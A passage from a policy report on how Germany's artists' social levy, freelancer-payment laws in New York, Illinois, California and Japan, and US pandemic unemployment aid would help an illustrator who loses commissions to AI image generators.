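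Taking other work can end the cover sooner. If a member also has a substantial non-artistic business, the artistic work must bring in more money than that business. An illustrator who earned €10,000 from drawing and €12,000 as a self-employed bookkeeper would fail that test, even though bookkeeping was a sensible response to losing clients.

### Does the levy push clients towards AI?

With the levy, the magazine pays €4,196 for the drawing. If it made a picture with a €20 AI subscription instead, it would save €4,176, compared with €3,980 without the levy.

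The extra €196 makes a client switch to AI only if they think the human drawing is worth between €3,980 and €4,176 more than the AI picture. Few clients are likely to be in such a narrow range at any one time. But as AI pictures improve, more clients see less extra value in a human drawing, and the levy makes each of them switch slightly sooner.

The levy would have to drive away about two of the illustrator's twelve clients before the illustrator was worse off. Each commission is worth €4,794 with the fund's contributions, so ten commissions with the fund bring in almost exactly as much as twelve without it. Clients would have to be extremely sensitive to price for a 4.9 percent increase to eliminate a sixth of all commissions.

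This calculation looks much worse for a freelancer outside the fund. Clients owe the same levy on that person's fees, so the freelancer runs the same risk of losing work but gets no insurance. Clients may also offer lower fees to cover part of the levy. A client with a fixed budget of €4,000 might offer €3,813, which comes to €4,000 with the levy. An insured illustrator would still benefit overall, but an uninsured one would lose €187.

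The levy's paperwork may deter clients as much as its cost. A dental practice that buys one drawing has to learn that the levy exists, register, keep records and possibly deal with an audit, none of which an AI subscription requires. The €1,000 allowance exempts clients who buy very little, but not a client who pays the illustrator's normal fee.

A larger worry is that falling demand could push up the rate, and a higher rate could reduce demand further. The concert promoters' association BDKV (2026) describes such a vicious circle, although it blames rising production costs and does not mention AI. Falling demand would not necessarily raise the rate. If fees and members' incomes both fell by 10 percent, the fund would need about 10 percent less money and the rate would barely change. If fees fell by 10 percent and incomes stayed the same, the rate needed in 2027 would rise from 5.9 to about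 6.6 percent.

The latest figures show some of this strain. The fees clients reported for 2025, though incomplete, were running 5.35 percent below those for 2024, while the fund expects members' incomes to rise in 2026 and 2027. The fund also expects fees to start growing again, but the visual artists' association doubts this because of cuts to public arts budgets and a weak market. The cuts and the weak market could also plausibly explain the 2025 fall, so it is not good evidence of AI displacement.

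### Pictures that AI makes and people repair

German courts and authorities do not seem to have settled how the levy applies to AI-made work. Under the general rule, a client who uses an image generator directly probably owes nothing. The levy applies to creative work by a "natural person", meaning a human being, not a company, as the Bavarian business association vbw (2024) explains, and an AI subscription is a payment to a company for software. The client also would not owe the levy for having an employee touch up the picture, since it covers only self-employed people.

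If the client pays the illustrator €1,500 to repair the AI picture, the levy probably does apply, at €73.50, because the illustrator is still self-employed and doing visual work for a fee. But a client could argue that removing an extra finger is technical correction rather than art, and that argument gets stronger as the human contribution gets smaller.

The answer would also affect the illustrator's insurance. If the fund decided that repairs were not artistic, income from them would not count towards the €3,900 minimum, and it could count against the illustrator under the rule that artistic work must predominate.

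### Proposals to charge AI companies

Lawmakers could reduce the levy's bias by making more companies pay it. In their coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised to keep the rate stable and extend the levy to the growing digital use of artistic works. In July 2026, the visual artists' association was still calling on the government to keep that promise. Pro Musik's *Ausweitung der Künstlersozialabgabe auf digitale Plattformen* (2026) proposes charging for-profit platforms that benefit heavily from the work artists present on them. That description fits a music-streaming service better than an image generator, so lawmakers would probably have to name AI companies explicitly.

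A percentage charge on AI subscriptions would do little to change clients' choices. At 4.9 percent, a €20 subscription would cost 98 cents more, while the levy on the illustrator's €4,000 drawing would still be €196. To remove the bias toward AI completely, a client would have to pay €196 each time AI replaced a commission of that size, and someone would have to identify those cases. A charge on AI companies is therefore more useful for raising money than for discouraging replacement.

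Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, suggested taxing AI revenue to pay for retraining, for instance in skilled trades or nursing, in an interview published on October 13, 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, reports that Wildberger said the same day that he was not talking about new taxes, although he did not rule out a future one. He gave no rate or timetable. Cornelißen objects that such a tax would target the tool instead of the problem.

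The German government made a more developed proposal in November, in its response to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The government has not published the response, but the news agency dpa reported its contents on November 27. Providers of generative AI would pay when their systems produce text, music, video or other content that competes with human work (Cornelißen 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). Collecting societies, which already gather royalties for authors and musicians, would pass the money on to copyright holders.

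Only those who let AI companies train on their works for free would get a share. Others could negotiate their own licenses, which is realistic for a large publisher but hardly for one illustrator.

Charging for output has a legal advantage over charging for training. A creator who sues over training must show that a company used a particular work, which is usually possible only if the work is recognizable in the AI's output. The training may also have taken place outside Europe. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig pointed to a case against the music generator Suno, in which a Munich court applied US law to training in the United States. Under the proposal, payment would be due for content generated in the EU wherever the company trained the model, even if no original work was recognizable in that content.

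The government itself warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get. Providers would probably pass the cost on to users, including illustrators who use AI in their own work. It is also unclear what counts as competing content. An advertising image probably does, but computer code might not. The collecting societies have an interest in the idea, since they would deduct their administrative costs from the payments. Representatives of two of them had called for charges on AI output before the government did.

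The main weakness for someone who has lost commissions is how the money would be shared. Suppose a collecting society had €10 million for 10,000 illustrators, 1,000 of whom had each lost €24,000 to AI. Equal shares would give everyone €1,000, which would cover about 4 percent of an affected illustrator's loss. Paying only the affected illustrators would give them €10,000 each, or about 42 percent. But copyright payments normally depend on the works people own, not on the income they have lost, so a successful illustrator with a large back catalog could receive more than a beginner who had lost every client.

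The plan has political support but is far from becoming law. According to *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026), Germany and 14 other EU countries, including France, Poland and Spain, urged the Commission on November 20 to propose new copyright rules soon. That appeal did not commit the other countries to Germany's payment model. The Commission plans a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, which the European Parliament and member states would then have to negotiate.

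## New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act and later freelancer-protection laws

Many freelancers have trouble getting paid even when clients want their work. *Demanding Rights in an On-Demand Economy* (Krinsky, Maxwell and Rawlinson, 2018) cites a national survey in which 36 percent of freelancers reported late payment in the past year, and 27 percent said a client had paid them less than it owed. New York City's Freelance Isn't Free Act, in force since May 2017, gives freelancers a right to a written contract and prompt payment. New York State, Illinois and California have since passed similar laws. A similar law in Japan, in force since November 2024, also requires clients to give notice before ending a long contract.

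More than a thousand New Yorkers have recovered money with the city's help. But these laws mainly protect work that a client has already ordered, so the illustrator in the example would recover none of the missing $24,000.

### What the New York City law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 140* (2016) covers people who work alone as independent contractors, whether or not they have set up a company. It leaves out lawyers, licensed medical professionals and some sales representatives. The client can be any business or private person, but not a government body.

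A job worth $800 or more needs a written contract. Smaller jobs also need one if they add up to at least $800 for the same client over 120 days, as four $200 articles would. The contract must list the services and their price, and state when the client will pay.

Under the city law, the client must pay by the agreed date or, if the contract doesn't give one, within 30 days after the freelancer finishes. This applies to jobs of any size and to jobs agreed by phone. The 30 days are a default, so a magazine that writes "payment after 120 days" into its contracts does not break the law. Once the work has started, the client may not offer to pay on time in return for a lower fee.

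Clients may not punish freelancers for using these rights, for example by refusing them further work. A freelancer who proves retaliation in court can claim the value of the contract. A freelancer whose only complaint is the lack of a written contract can claim $250, but must show that they asked for one before starting work.

### From an unpaid invoice to court

Suppose the example illustrator works in New York City and delivers a drawing to a magazine on March 1. The magazine ordered it by phone for $4,000 and never sent a contract, so payment is due by March 31. The magazine doesn't pay, and on April 1 the illustrator complains to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

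The department has 20 days to send the magazine the complaint by certified mail. The magazine then has 20 days to prove that it has paid or explain why it hasn't, and the department has another 20 days to forward the response to the illustrator. If both use the full time, the illustrator hears back around May 31.

The department can't order the magazine to pay, but its letter puts some pressure on the magazine. The letter lists the damages a court could award, and if the magazine doesn't reply, a court will presume it broke the law unless it proves otherwise. According to DCWP's *5-Year Report on NYC's Freelance Isn't Free Act* (2023), clients replied to 74 percent of complaints. After one client replied, the graphic designer who had complained emailed that she would seek double damages in small claims court. The client sent her the outstanding $1,400 or so within the hour.

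If the magazine still refuses, the illustrator has six years to sue. A win would bring $8,000, twice the unpaid fee, plus $4,000 because there was no written contract. The magazine would also have to pay the illustrator's reasonable legal fees. In an ordinary breach-of-contract lawsuit, the illustrator would normally recover only the unpaid $4,000, and a lawyer could easily cost more.

### Complaints and recoveries since 2017

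The city's reports give the following totals. Figures from 2019 to 2023 cover fiscal years, and the last two rows cover calendar years.

| Period | Complaints | Freelancers who reported a payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 to April 2018 | 264 | About 125 | $254,866 |
| 2019 | 722 | 261 | $856,863 |
| 2020 | 664 | 141 | $475,093 |
| 2021 | 300 | 65 | $303,465 |
| 2022 | 348 | 146 | $671,150 |
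| 2023 | 508 | 160 | $606,021 |
| 2024 | 763 | 65 | $226,218 |
| 2025 | 829 | 44 | $123,326 |

The program started well. In the first year, 61 percent of the freelancers who reported a payment problem had their money within 90 days, and 90 percent of those who received anything got the full amount. Almost all of them were paid without going to court.

Later results look much worse. In 2019 the number of freelancers who reported a payment equaled 36 percent of that year's complaints, but by 2025 it was 5 percent. The median case took 145 days in 2025, up from 133 in 2024, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* for those years. The city learns about payments mainly from the freelancers themselves, so the true numbers are higher. The drop may mean only that fewer people now report how their case ended, and the published data can't show whether the program has become less effective or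 just worse at following up.

Of the 263 complainants who answered a follow-up survey covering the years up to 2023, 40 percent had received everything they were owed, 9 percent had received part of it and 49 percent had received nothing. The 42 who went to court had done worst, with 31 still unpaid when they answered. This does not prove that suing is ineffective, because the most stubborn clients are the most likely to end up in court, and the city sends the survey within about six months, when some cases would still have been open. But even a judgment does not guarantee payment. Two freelancers who won judgments in the act's first year were still waiting for the money when the city published its report.

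Mediation and arbitration had better results. Of the 24 people who tried either, 13 had been paid in full and three in part. The sample is small, and clients who agree to mediate are probably more willing to pay in the first place.

### The city's own cases

The city itself can sue a client only if it has reason to believe that the client repeatedly breaks the law. It first did so in 2021, suing the fashion publisher L'Officiel USA after more than 20 writers, photographers, illustrators and others complained. L'Officiel settled in 2023 and agreed to pay 41 freelancers more than $275,000, double what it owed them.

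The city has since settled other cases without suing. BuzzFeed agreed to more than $45,000 in relief for freelancers it had paid late, according to the Editorial Freelancers Association's *EFA Executive Director Quoted in City Announcement on Major Freelance Rights Victory*. The city also obtained more than half a million dollars for 350 freelancers from Splashlight, a production company that had paid on time for fewer than one in five of its freelance contracts (Levine 2026, *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks to Freelancers Union*).

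Just over two dozen freelancers had complained about Splashlight, so most of the people who got money had not filed a complaint. City settlements in 2025 provided $549,241 for 366 workers, over four times as much as individual complainants reported recovering that year. Investigating a client's whole payment record seems a much better use of public money than relaying letters about one invoice at a time. Yet the city opened only two such investigations in 2024 and one in 2025, and filed no lawsuits in either year.

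DCWP concluded in 2023 that the act "appears to be effective and working as intended", but the sponsor of the later state bill argued in a memo, reproduced in *Bill Number* (2024), that the department lacked the resources to deal with thousands of cases and the power to make anyone pay. Both had an interest in their conclusion, since the department was judging its own program and the sponsor wanted a new law. Neither measured whether clients pay more promptly because they know about the double damages, which is the act's most important possible effect. That would require comparing how often New York freelancers were paid late before and after 2017, and there seems to be no such study.

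### Freelancers who never complain

Krinsky and colleagues estimated that clients paid more than 150,000 New York freelancers late or not at all each year, and that fewer than two in every thousand of them asked the city for help. The estimate is rough because it applies a national survey to the city's freelancers, but a more exact number would hardly change the conclusion that few asked for help. The 829 complaints in 2025 would still be fewer than six for every thousand freelancers in that estimate.

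The people who complained in the first year were not typical of the city's freelancers. Almost half were under 30, compared with 9 percent of all freelancers in the city, and 97 percent spoke mainly English, compared with half. Seventy-two percent worked in arts and entertainment. Photographers, who made up only 2 percent of the city's freelancers, filed 11 percent of complaints, while film and video editors filed 9 percent and journalists 8 percent. The median complainant earned $47,500 a year, almost exactly what the example illustrator earned before losing clients.

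Creative freelancers may have complained more because their clients pay worse, or because their professional associations told them about the law. The city has not published a similar breakdown by trade for later years, so its data can't show whether the trades losing work to AI now have more trouble getting paid.

Some freelancers probably keep quiet because they fear losing the client. AI could strengthen that fear. An illustrator with six clients left has more to lose from a dispute with one of them than an illustrator with twelve. A magazine could also punish an illustrator for complaining by switching to AI pictures and saying they were cheaper. The illustrator would then have to prove that the complaint was the real reason, which is hard when so many other magazines are switching anyway.

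### Laws in New York State, Illinois and California

New York State's law took effect on August 28, 2024 (Kimura and Redmond 2024, *New York Enacts Statewide “Freelance Isn’t Free” Legislation*). The original bill would have put the state labor department in charge of complaints, but the final law gives enforcement to the attorney general. The attorney general can seek repayment for a single freelancer (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1414*), whereas the city has to show a pattern of violations. The attorney general does not seem to have announced a case under the law yet.

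The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0417* closes the gap in the city's payment rule by barring contracts from setting a payment date more than 30 days after the freelancer delivers. The act covers products as well as services, and it applies if either the freelancer or the client is in Illinois. But the state's labor department only passes information between the two sides and may offer mediation. The Illinois Department of Labor's *Freelance Worker Protection Act* states that the department will not help collect the money.

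The California Legislature's *SB-988 Freelance Worker Protection Act* (2024) has the lowest threshold, $250. It takes its list of protected professions from the section of the Labor Code that exempts illustrators, translators and others from the ABC test. Workers whom the legislature had removed from AB 5 therefore got more modest protection four years later. California did not set up a complaint service like New York City's, so a freelancer with an unpaid invoice must sue or persuade a public prosecutor to do so.

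| | New York State | Illinois | California | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | July 2024 | January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Smallest job covered | $800 over 120 days for the written contract | $500 over 120 days | $250 over 120 days | No minimum |
| Payment deadline | Date in the contract, or 30 days | 30 days at most | Date in the contract, or 30 days | 60 days at most |
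| Remedy for late payment | Double damages and legal fees | Double the unpaid amount and legal fees | Up to double the unpaid amount, and legal fees | Regulators can tell or order the client to comply |
| Enforced by | Freelancer or attorney general | Freelancer or attorney general, with the labor department as go-between | Freelancer or public prosecutor | Fair Trade Commission, small-business agency and labor ministry |

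The three American laws treat the illustrator's claim for an unpaid $4,000 in nearly the same way. Under each, the illustrator can claim up to $8,000 but must bring the claim alone unless a public lawyer takes up the case. Figures on how often freelancers have used the newer laws are hard to find. Illinois requires its labor department to report on complaints a year after the act took effect, which would allow a comparison with New York City.

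### Japan's rules for longer contracts

Japan's law protects people who take on commissioned work and have no employees. Clients' duties increase with the length of the contract, according to an overview by an official at the Japan Fair Trade Commission (小林 2025, *フリーランス・事業者間取引適正化等法の概要及び勧告事例について*). Every client must state the terms. Clients with employees must also pay within 60 days of receiving the work and have a system for dealing with harassment.

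For contracts of a month or more, the law also bars clients from refusing finished work without good reason, cutting the agreed fee, demanding free extras or setting an unfairly low price. The rule on prices might help an illustrator whose client uses the threat of AI to push a fee from $4,000 to $3,000. But if regulators judge a price by what other clients pay, the rule will help less as AI drives down fees across the trade.

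Under the strongest rule, which is Japan's, a client who wants to end or not renew a contract of six months or more must normally give the freelancer 30 days' notice, and must explain the decision if asked. No American law described here gives freelancers anything similar. The Japanese rule applies even when only one person loses work, unlike the US federal notice law for employees.

The example illustrator would not benefit, because none of the twelve clients signed a contract for six months. The illustrator from the AB 5 example, who earned $48,000 a year from one video-game studio, might benefit if they lived in Japan and had a one-year contract. The studio would then have to give a month's notice before switching to an image generator. A month's income is about $4,000. In California, the same illustrator could claim up to $11,700 in unemployment benefits if the studio were legally their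 employer.

The rule requires a month's notice but no pay during that month, so a studio that pays by the drawing might send no work in that time unless the contract guarantees a minimum. The notice still gives a freelancer time to look for other clients, which matters most to someone who has only one.

The duty to explain could also help trace lost work to AI. If a Japanese client answers that it now uses AI, the freelancer has written evidence of the cause, which a public insurance fund could use to decide claims. For now the answer has no financial consequences, since the law does not prohibit clients from replacing freelancers with AI.

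### How Japan has enforced its law

The Japanese authorities sent questionnaires to 30,000 clients and used the answers to find violations without waiting for freelancers to complain, according to the Small and Medium Enterprise Agency's (中小企業庁) *フリーランス・事業者間取引適正化等法第２章の処理状況について* (2026). The agency gave clients guidance or similar instructions 1,191 times in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025 and 1,227 times in the following year. Most of the problems it found were failures to state the terms of a job properly.

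Reports from freelancers to the agency rose from 57 to 430 between the two years, and inspections rose from one to 119. Part of the increase is because the law was in force for only five months of the first year. At the same monthly rate, a full first year would have brought about 137 reports, so 430 is still roughly three times as many. Freelancers are evidently learning about the law, but the authorities still contact far more clients on their own initiative than freelancers report to them.

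Japan's Fair Trade Commission began with industries where it expected problems. In March 2025 it told 45 companies in video games, animation, relaxation and fitness to correct their contracts (MLex, *45 Japanese companies first to face enforcement under freelance-protection law*, 2025). In June 2025 it took its first formal public action, against the publishers Shogakukan and Kobunsha. Shogakukan had not told 191 writers, photographers and others basic terms such as their pay and payment date, according to The Japan Times.

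Later that month the commission found that Shimamura Music, which runs music schools, had made 11 freelancers give unpaid trial lessons (MLex 2025, *Japan’s Shimamura Music violated freelance worker protection law, JFTC says*). According to a newspaper report, the commission also planned to act against the publisher Kadokawa in a case involving about 100 writers, stylists and illustrators (cited in Pineda, *Japanese Agency to Warn Kadokawa on Alleged Violations of Freelance Act*).

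In February 2026, the commission issued a formal recommendation to the news agency Kyodo News (公正取引委員会 2026, *株式会社共同通信社に対する勧告について*). In August it acted against Jtop, a delivery company that had deducted more than the actual bank-transfer fees from the pay of 138 contractors. Jtop paid back 481,031 yen, or about $22 per person, according to MLex's *Jtop receives corrective recommendation under Japan's freelance worker law* (2026). Few people would sue over $22, so the case shows the value of a regulator that can look for small violations affecting many people.

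The penalties in Japan's law are mild. Regulators can inspect a company, publish its name and order it to comply, and according to JILPT, a Japanese labor research institute, the law punishes those who violate an order or refuse an inspection. But freelancers can't collect double damages as they can in New York, so a client who doesn't pay mainly risks bad publicity. That may be enough to influence a well-known publisher, but a small, little-known company has less to fear.

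All of these cases concern contract terms, pay or unpaid work. The 30-day notice rule is the closest to job-loss protection, but it has the least evidence behind it. There seem to be no published figures on how often clients give the required notice or what happens when they don't. The small-business agency's figures cover only the part of the law on fair dealing, and the notice rule is in a different part, which the labor ministry enforces.

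### What the laws say about AI

The New York City, Illinois and California laws do not mention AI. Levine warned in the May 2026 speech that large technology companies wanted to "scrape, harvest, and appropriate creative work", but proposed no new rule for freelancers' contracts.

Under California's law, once a freelancer has started work, the client may not make prompt payment depend on getting more intellectual property rights than the contract grants, a rule that could matter for AI training. A magazine that had received the illustrator's drawing could not demand the right to train an image generator on it as a condition of paying on time. If the magazine tried, a court could award the illustrator the value of the contract, $4,000. But the magazine could lawfully ask for the same right before the work began, and an illustrator who needed the commission might agree.

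Japan's ban on demanding free extras may go further. In June 2026 the economy ministry described advertising companies that had made the firms producing their advertisements hand over intellectual property for free (METI 2026). Some had also cancelled orders without covering the producers' costs to date. The ministry was applying a separate law on subcontracting, but the freelancer law contains similar bans for contracts of a month or more. If a client cancelled a Japanese freelancer's two-month project because an AI image would do, the freelancer could therefore probably claim the expenses already incurred. The law might also stop a client who had agreed on a price from later demanding the right to train AI on the work for free. Regulators do not seem to have tested either idea in a case about AI.

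New guidelines for Japan's film and anime industries also encourage clearer contracts and payment for additional work, according to MLex's *Japan sets out film, anime guidelines on creator contracting practices* (2026). That could help an artist whose client keeps sending back AI images for repairs.

### Can a written contract protect against AI?

These laws are useful for their intended purpose of getting freelancers paid. They apply however many clients a freelancer has, and the client who owed the money is the one who pays. An unpaid invoice also does more harm when a freelancer has already lost half their work to AI. But the laws don't require the illustrator's six lost clients to commission more work.

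Supporters can reply that a written contract could do more than record a price. It could bar the client from training AI on the drawing, or require the client to pay half the fee if it cancels. If one of the six lost clients had commissioned a drawing this year and dropped it halfway for an AI picture, that cancellation term would have given the illustrator $2,000. The contract could also define the work precisely. A freelancer who agrees to repair one AI image for $1,500, with two rounds of changes, can charge extra for a third.

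The American laws require a list of services, a price and a payment date. The two sides have to negotiate everything else, including any cancellation fee or ban on AI training. Freelancers whose clients can easily replace them probably need these terms most, but they are in a poor position to insist on them.

The wording of an AI clause could also affect how much a freelancer can recover in court. The New York City law gives double damages for unpaid compensation, but not for every breach of contract. If a client broke a promise not to train AI on a drawing, the illustrator would have an ordinary contract claim, with no automatic right to double damages or legal fees. If the contract instead set a $1,000 fee for AI training, an unpaid fee might count as part of the agreed compensation, and the illustrator could then claim $2,000. The same reasoning might apply to cancellation fees. Courts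 would have to decide whether the law covers these fees, and the illustrator would first have to find out that the client had used the drawing.

New York City could make AI terms more common without passing a new law. The act lets the city require additional contract terms that help both sides understand their obligations, and it requires the city to publish free model contracts. The city could add a cancellation fee and a choice of AI terms to those model contracts, or require every contract to state whether the client may use the work to train AI. Freelancers would then know what they were selling and could ask for more money, though clients would not have to give up the right to train AI on the work.

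Like the paperwork for Germany's levy, each extra requirement adds a little to the trouble of hiring a person instead of using an image generator. A one-page standard tick-box form would keep the added trouble small.

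## Public income support: US pandemic unemployment aid and Ireland's income for artists

Governments can also pay freelancers directly when they lack work, even if no client has signed an agreement, paid a levy or owes an invoice. The United States did this for millions of people during the COVID-19 pandemic through a temporary program called Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week, whether or not they had work.

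Payments on this scale could replace more than half of the example illustrator's lost $24,000. But PUA ended in September 2021 after heavy losses to fraud, and Ireland chose its first recipients by lottery, so most artists who lost commissions got nothing. Some Democratic senators want a permanent allowance for people unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Under the 2025 version of their bill, an illustrator who still had steady work, but only half as much as before, would receive nothing unless unemployment was high.

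### How Pandemic Unemployment Assistance worked

Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in March 2020 for people who could not get regular unemployment insurance, such as independent contractors. Applicants had to be unable to work for a reason connected with COVID-19, such as the closure of their workplace, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Labor Department also let freelancers claim if the pandemic had significantly reduced their usual work, without having to close their business first, as many countries require. An illustrator whose clients had switched to AI would not have qualified, however large the loss, because the cause was not COVID-19.

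The states ran the program, but the federal government paid for it, so applicants didn't need a record of past contributions. States were supposed to calculate benefits from a freelancer's net profit (income after business expenses) much as they do from an employee's wages. At California's rates, if the example illustrator had no expenses, last year's $48,000 in fees would give the maximum of $450 a week, as the same amount in wages would for an employee. A photographer with the same fees but $24,000 in studio and equipment costs would get about $231 a week.

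GAO found an average benefit of $232 a week across 40 states, ranging from $113 in the lowest state to $326 in the highest. Congress also added a flat supplement to every unemployment benefit, which was $600 a week until the end of July 2020 and $300 a week from late December 2020. A freelancer on the average benefit therefore got $832 a week in the first months, nearly three-quarters of which was unrelated to past earnings.

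Pandemic Unemployment Assistance supported 14.6 million people at its peak in August 2020, half of everyone on unemployment benefits, according to the National Employment Law Project's *7 Things We Learned About Unemployment Insurance During the Pandemic* (2021). Many of them were not freelancers, because the program also accepted people with too little work history for regular benefits. JPMorganChase cites Labor Department data in which the self-employed made up 41 percent of eligible claimants in 2020 and 49 percent in 2021. Applying the 2020 share to the peak gives about 6 million self-employed people. The true number was probably lower, because the count of claims includes fraudulent ones.

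### Late payments and low benefits

Most states had begun paying by the end of May 2020, about two months after Congress created the program, which is quick for a new benefit. But GAO found that people commonly waited ten weeks for their first payment, The Washington Times (2022) reported. In ten weeks, an illustrator who had earned $923 a week and lost every client would have missed more than $9,000 of income.

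The first payments were also often too small. To get money out quickly, most states paid everyone the minimum and planned to recalculate once claimants had documented their earnings. In late 2020, CBS News reported that GAO had found most states were still paying the minimum instead of what people's earnings entitled them to. By then, the $600 supplement that had made the low payments easier to bear had expired.

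Freelancers who also had a part-time job could do worst. Their wages made them eligible for regular unemployment insurance, so they had to claim that instead of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), and the state ignored their freelance income when it set the benefit. Marketplace (2020) interviewed Jennifer Cogan, a tango instructor in San Francisco who would have qualified for $386 a week under PUA but faced being moved to the regular system.

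If the illustrator had also earned $5,200 last year teaching an evening class, the regular formula would count only those wages, $1,300 a quarter, and pay about $50 a week. That is $400 a week less than the illustrator would have received without the teaching job. Congress later offered people in this position another $100 a week if they had at least $5,000 in self-employment income, which would have replaced a quarter of the illustrator's loss.

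Many people combine freelance and employed work, and someone losing commissions to AI may well take a part-time job to get by. A permanent scheme would need to add the two kinds of income together before calculating the benefit.

### Fraud and weak checks

For the first nine months, applicants only had to certify their own work history and their reason for not working. In December 2020 Congress began requiring documents proving earlier employment or self-employment, and told states to have procedures for checking applicants' identities.

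GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud in all pandemic-era unemployment programs came to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. The Labor Department objected that the estimate was probably too high. The figure covers regular unemployment insurance as well as PUA, but GAO found higher fraud rates in PUA. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes that including PUA was a key reason the estimate was roughly double GAO's previous one.

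By March 2023, states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments of pandemic unemployment aid, including honest mistakes, and recovered $6.8 billion, or about 12 percent. They had classified only $5.3 billion of the overpayments as fraud.

The fraud made some of the evidence about whom the program helped unreliable. When GAO compared groups of applicants in five states, it left out Arizona because so many claims there looked suspicious.

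These losses are a serious objection to aid based on people's own declarations, but much of the fraud seems to have been identity theft. In one sample of payments, auditors found an email address associated with more than 2,000 others. Some thieves hijacked the bank accounts of people with legitimate claims. States can prevent much of this with ordinary checks that many lacked at the start. In April 2020, only 35 percent of the states that answered GAO's survey were verifying government identity documents for PUA, compared with 85 percent at the peak. The share using data analysis to spot unusual claims rose from 44 to 92 percent.

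A new scheme could set up these checks before paying anyone. It would also have to apply any checks it added later to existing recipients, which GAO identified as a key lesson from PUA. But confirming that an applicant is a real illustrator would not show whether they had lost work.

### Who can confirm that a freelancer has lost work?

GAO explains that states check regular unemployment insurance claims with an employer but could not do so for many PUA claims. A freelance illustrator's former client could confirm that it bought a drawing last year, but it may not know whether the illustrator has found other work since.

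Tax returns are good evidence of past income, but they arrive late. If the illustrator's clients left in January 2026, the tax return showing the loss would not be due until April 2027. In the meantime, the state could base payments on the illustrator's own estimate of their income and correct the amount once the return was filed. Germany's fund for artists lets members estimate their income in this way. If the year turned out better than expected, the illustrator might have to repay money they had already spent on rent.

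It is also hard to tell which weeks a freelancer was out of work. Suppose the illustrator works steadily and delivers a drawing about every two months. If the state counts income as the work is done, the illustrator earns $462 every week and gets about $104 a week at California's rates. If it counts income when clients pay, the illustrator earns $4,000 in each of six weeks and nothing in the other 46, and could get $450 in each of those 46 weeks until the benefit ran out. Freelancers can often choose when to send an invoice, so counting by payment date would give them a reason to bunch their income.

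Annual accounts avoid that problem, but they don't show why income fell. During the pandemic, officials knew the government had closed the theaters, so an actor's claim was plausible without further evidence. An illustrator may lose only some clients to AI, and each lost commission is hard to trace to it, so a similar declaration is much less convincing.

### Premiums that no one has paid

PUA was an emergency program, so Congress could cover freelancers even though they had paid nothing into unemployment insurance. A permanent scheme would need regular funding. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, describes two options. The government could charge the self-employed the same unemployment taxes that employers pay, which would guarantee their benefits, or it could let them choose whether to join.

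When people can choose whether to join, the insurance tends to end up with too few members and too many claims. Suppose 1,000 illustrators could buy a policy that pays $6,500 to anyone who loses half their work. Each year, 900 of them have a 5 percent chance of losing that much, and the other 100, whose clients are already experimenting with AI, have a 50 percent chance. The insurer should expect 95 claims, costing $617,500, so it would have to charge each member about $618.

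That is a poor deal for the safer illustrators, whose expected payout is only $325. If all 900 of them stayed out, the insurer would have to charge the remaining 100 people $3,250 each. Economists call this adverse selection.

European countries have tried to limit this with strict rules on joining. People in Austria have six months after becoming self-employed to decide whether to join its unemployment insurance, and they must keep to that decision for eight years. Germany lets some people who leave a job for self-employment stay insured if they apply within three months. Only a small share of the self-employed in either country have joined. People just starting out have little money to spare and may not expect to fail.

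The German scheme also shows how an insurer can avoid measuring a freelancer's profit. It usually bases the benefit for long-standing self-employed members on their level of qualification. But Germany counts people as unemployed only if they work fewer than 15 hours a week. The illustrator, left with half of a full-time workload, would probably work about 20 hours a week and get nothing.

Compulsory membership would prevent adverse selection, since illustrators at less risk of losing work could not leave. They would still pay more than they could expect to receive, and some would resent it. In the first year, people who had just lost work would not yet have contributed. Taxpayers could cover their claims, but employers who had paid unemployment taxes for decades might reasonably object to others getting benefits without having contributed.

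### The Jobseeker Allowance

Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats have proposed a Jobseeker Allowance in several bills. It would pay a flat benefit out of federal funds, without charging premiums, to people who have no unemployment insurance or would get very little from it, including the self-employed and people looking for their first job. The 2025 version, set out in the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), would pay $250 a week in 2027 for up to 26 weeks, and the amount would rise with inflation.

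A flat benefit makes proof of past income mostly unnecessary, and nobody would need to prove they were dismissed. Applicants must be unemployed or partly employed, available for work and actively looking for it. The bill lets freelancers meet the last condition through approved activities aimed at resuming self-employment, such as business counseling, if they keep a record. They could lose the allowance for refusing a suitable job, but not for refusing one outside their training and experience or one with substantially worse pay or conditions than similar local work.

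Earnings from partial work would sharply reduce the allowance. The illustrator could earn $62.50 in a week without any reduction, and would then lose 75 cents of the allowance for each extra dollar. The allowance would fall to about $109 at $250 of earnings, and would stop if the illustrator earned more than that.

An illustrator who spread the six remaining commissions over the whole year would earn $462 a week and never qualify for aid, but one who finished a drawing a month and then had no work for the other six months could collect $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500.

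The 2025 bill is much more generous in a recession. When a state's or the country's unemployment rate reached 7.5 percent, a freelancer who could document at least $10,000 in earnings the previous year would get a supplement. This would normally raise the weekly allowance to 1.4 percent of those earnings, up to two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The illustrator's allowance would be $672, and the amount they could earn without losing it would also rise. If they worked steadily, they would get about $452 a week on top of the $462 from drawing, for a total close to their old income of $923.

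AI could devastate illustration without moving the unemployment rate enough to set off this trigger. Illustrators are a tiny part of the workforce, and one who has lost half their commissions still counts as employed. The generous version would therefore take effect only if AI or something else had also put many other people out of work.

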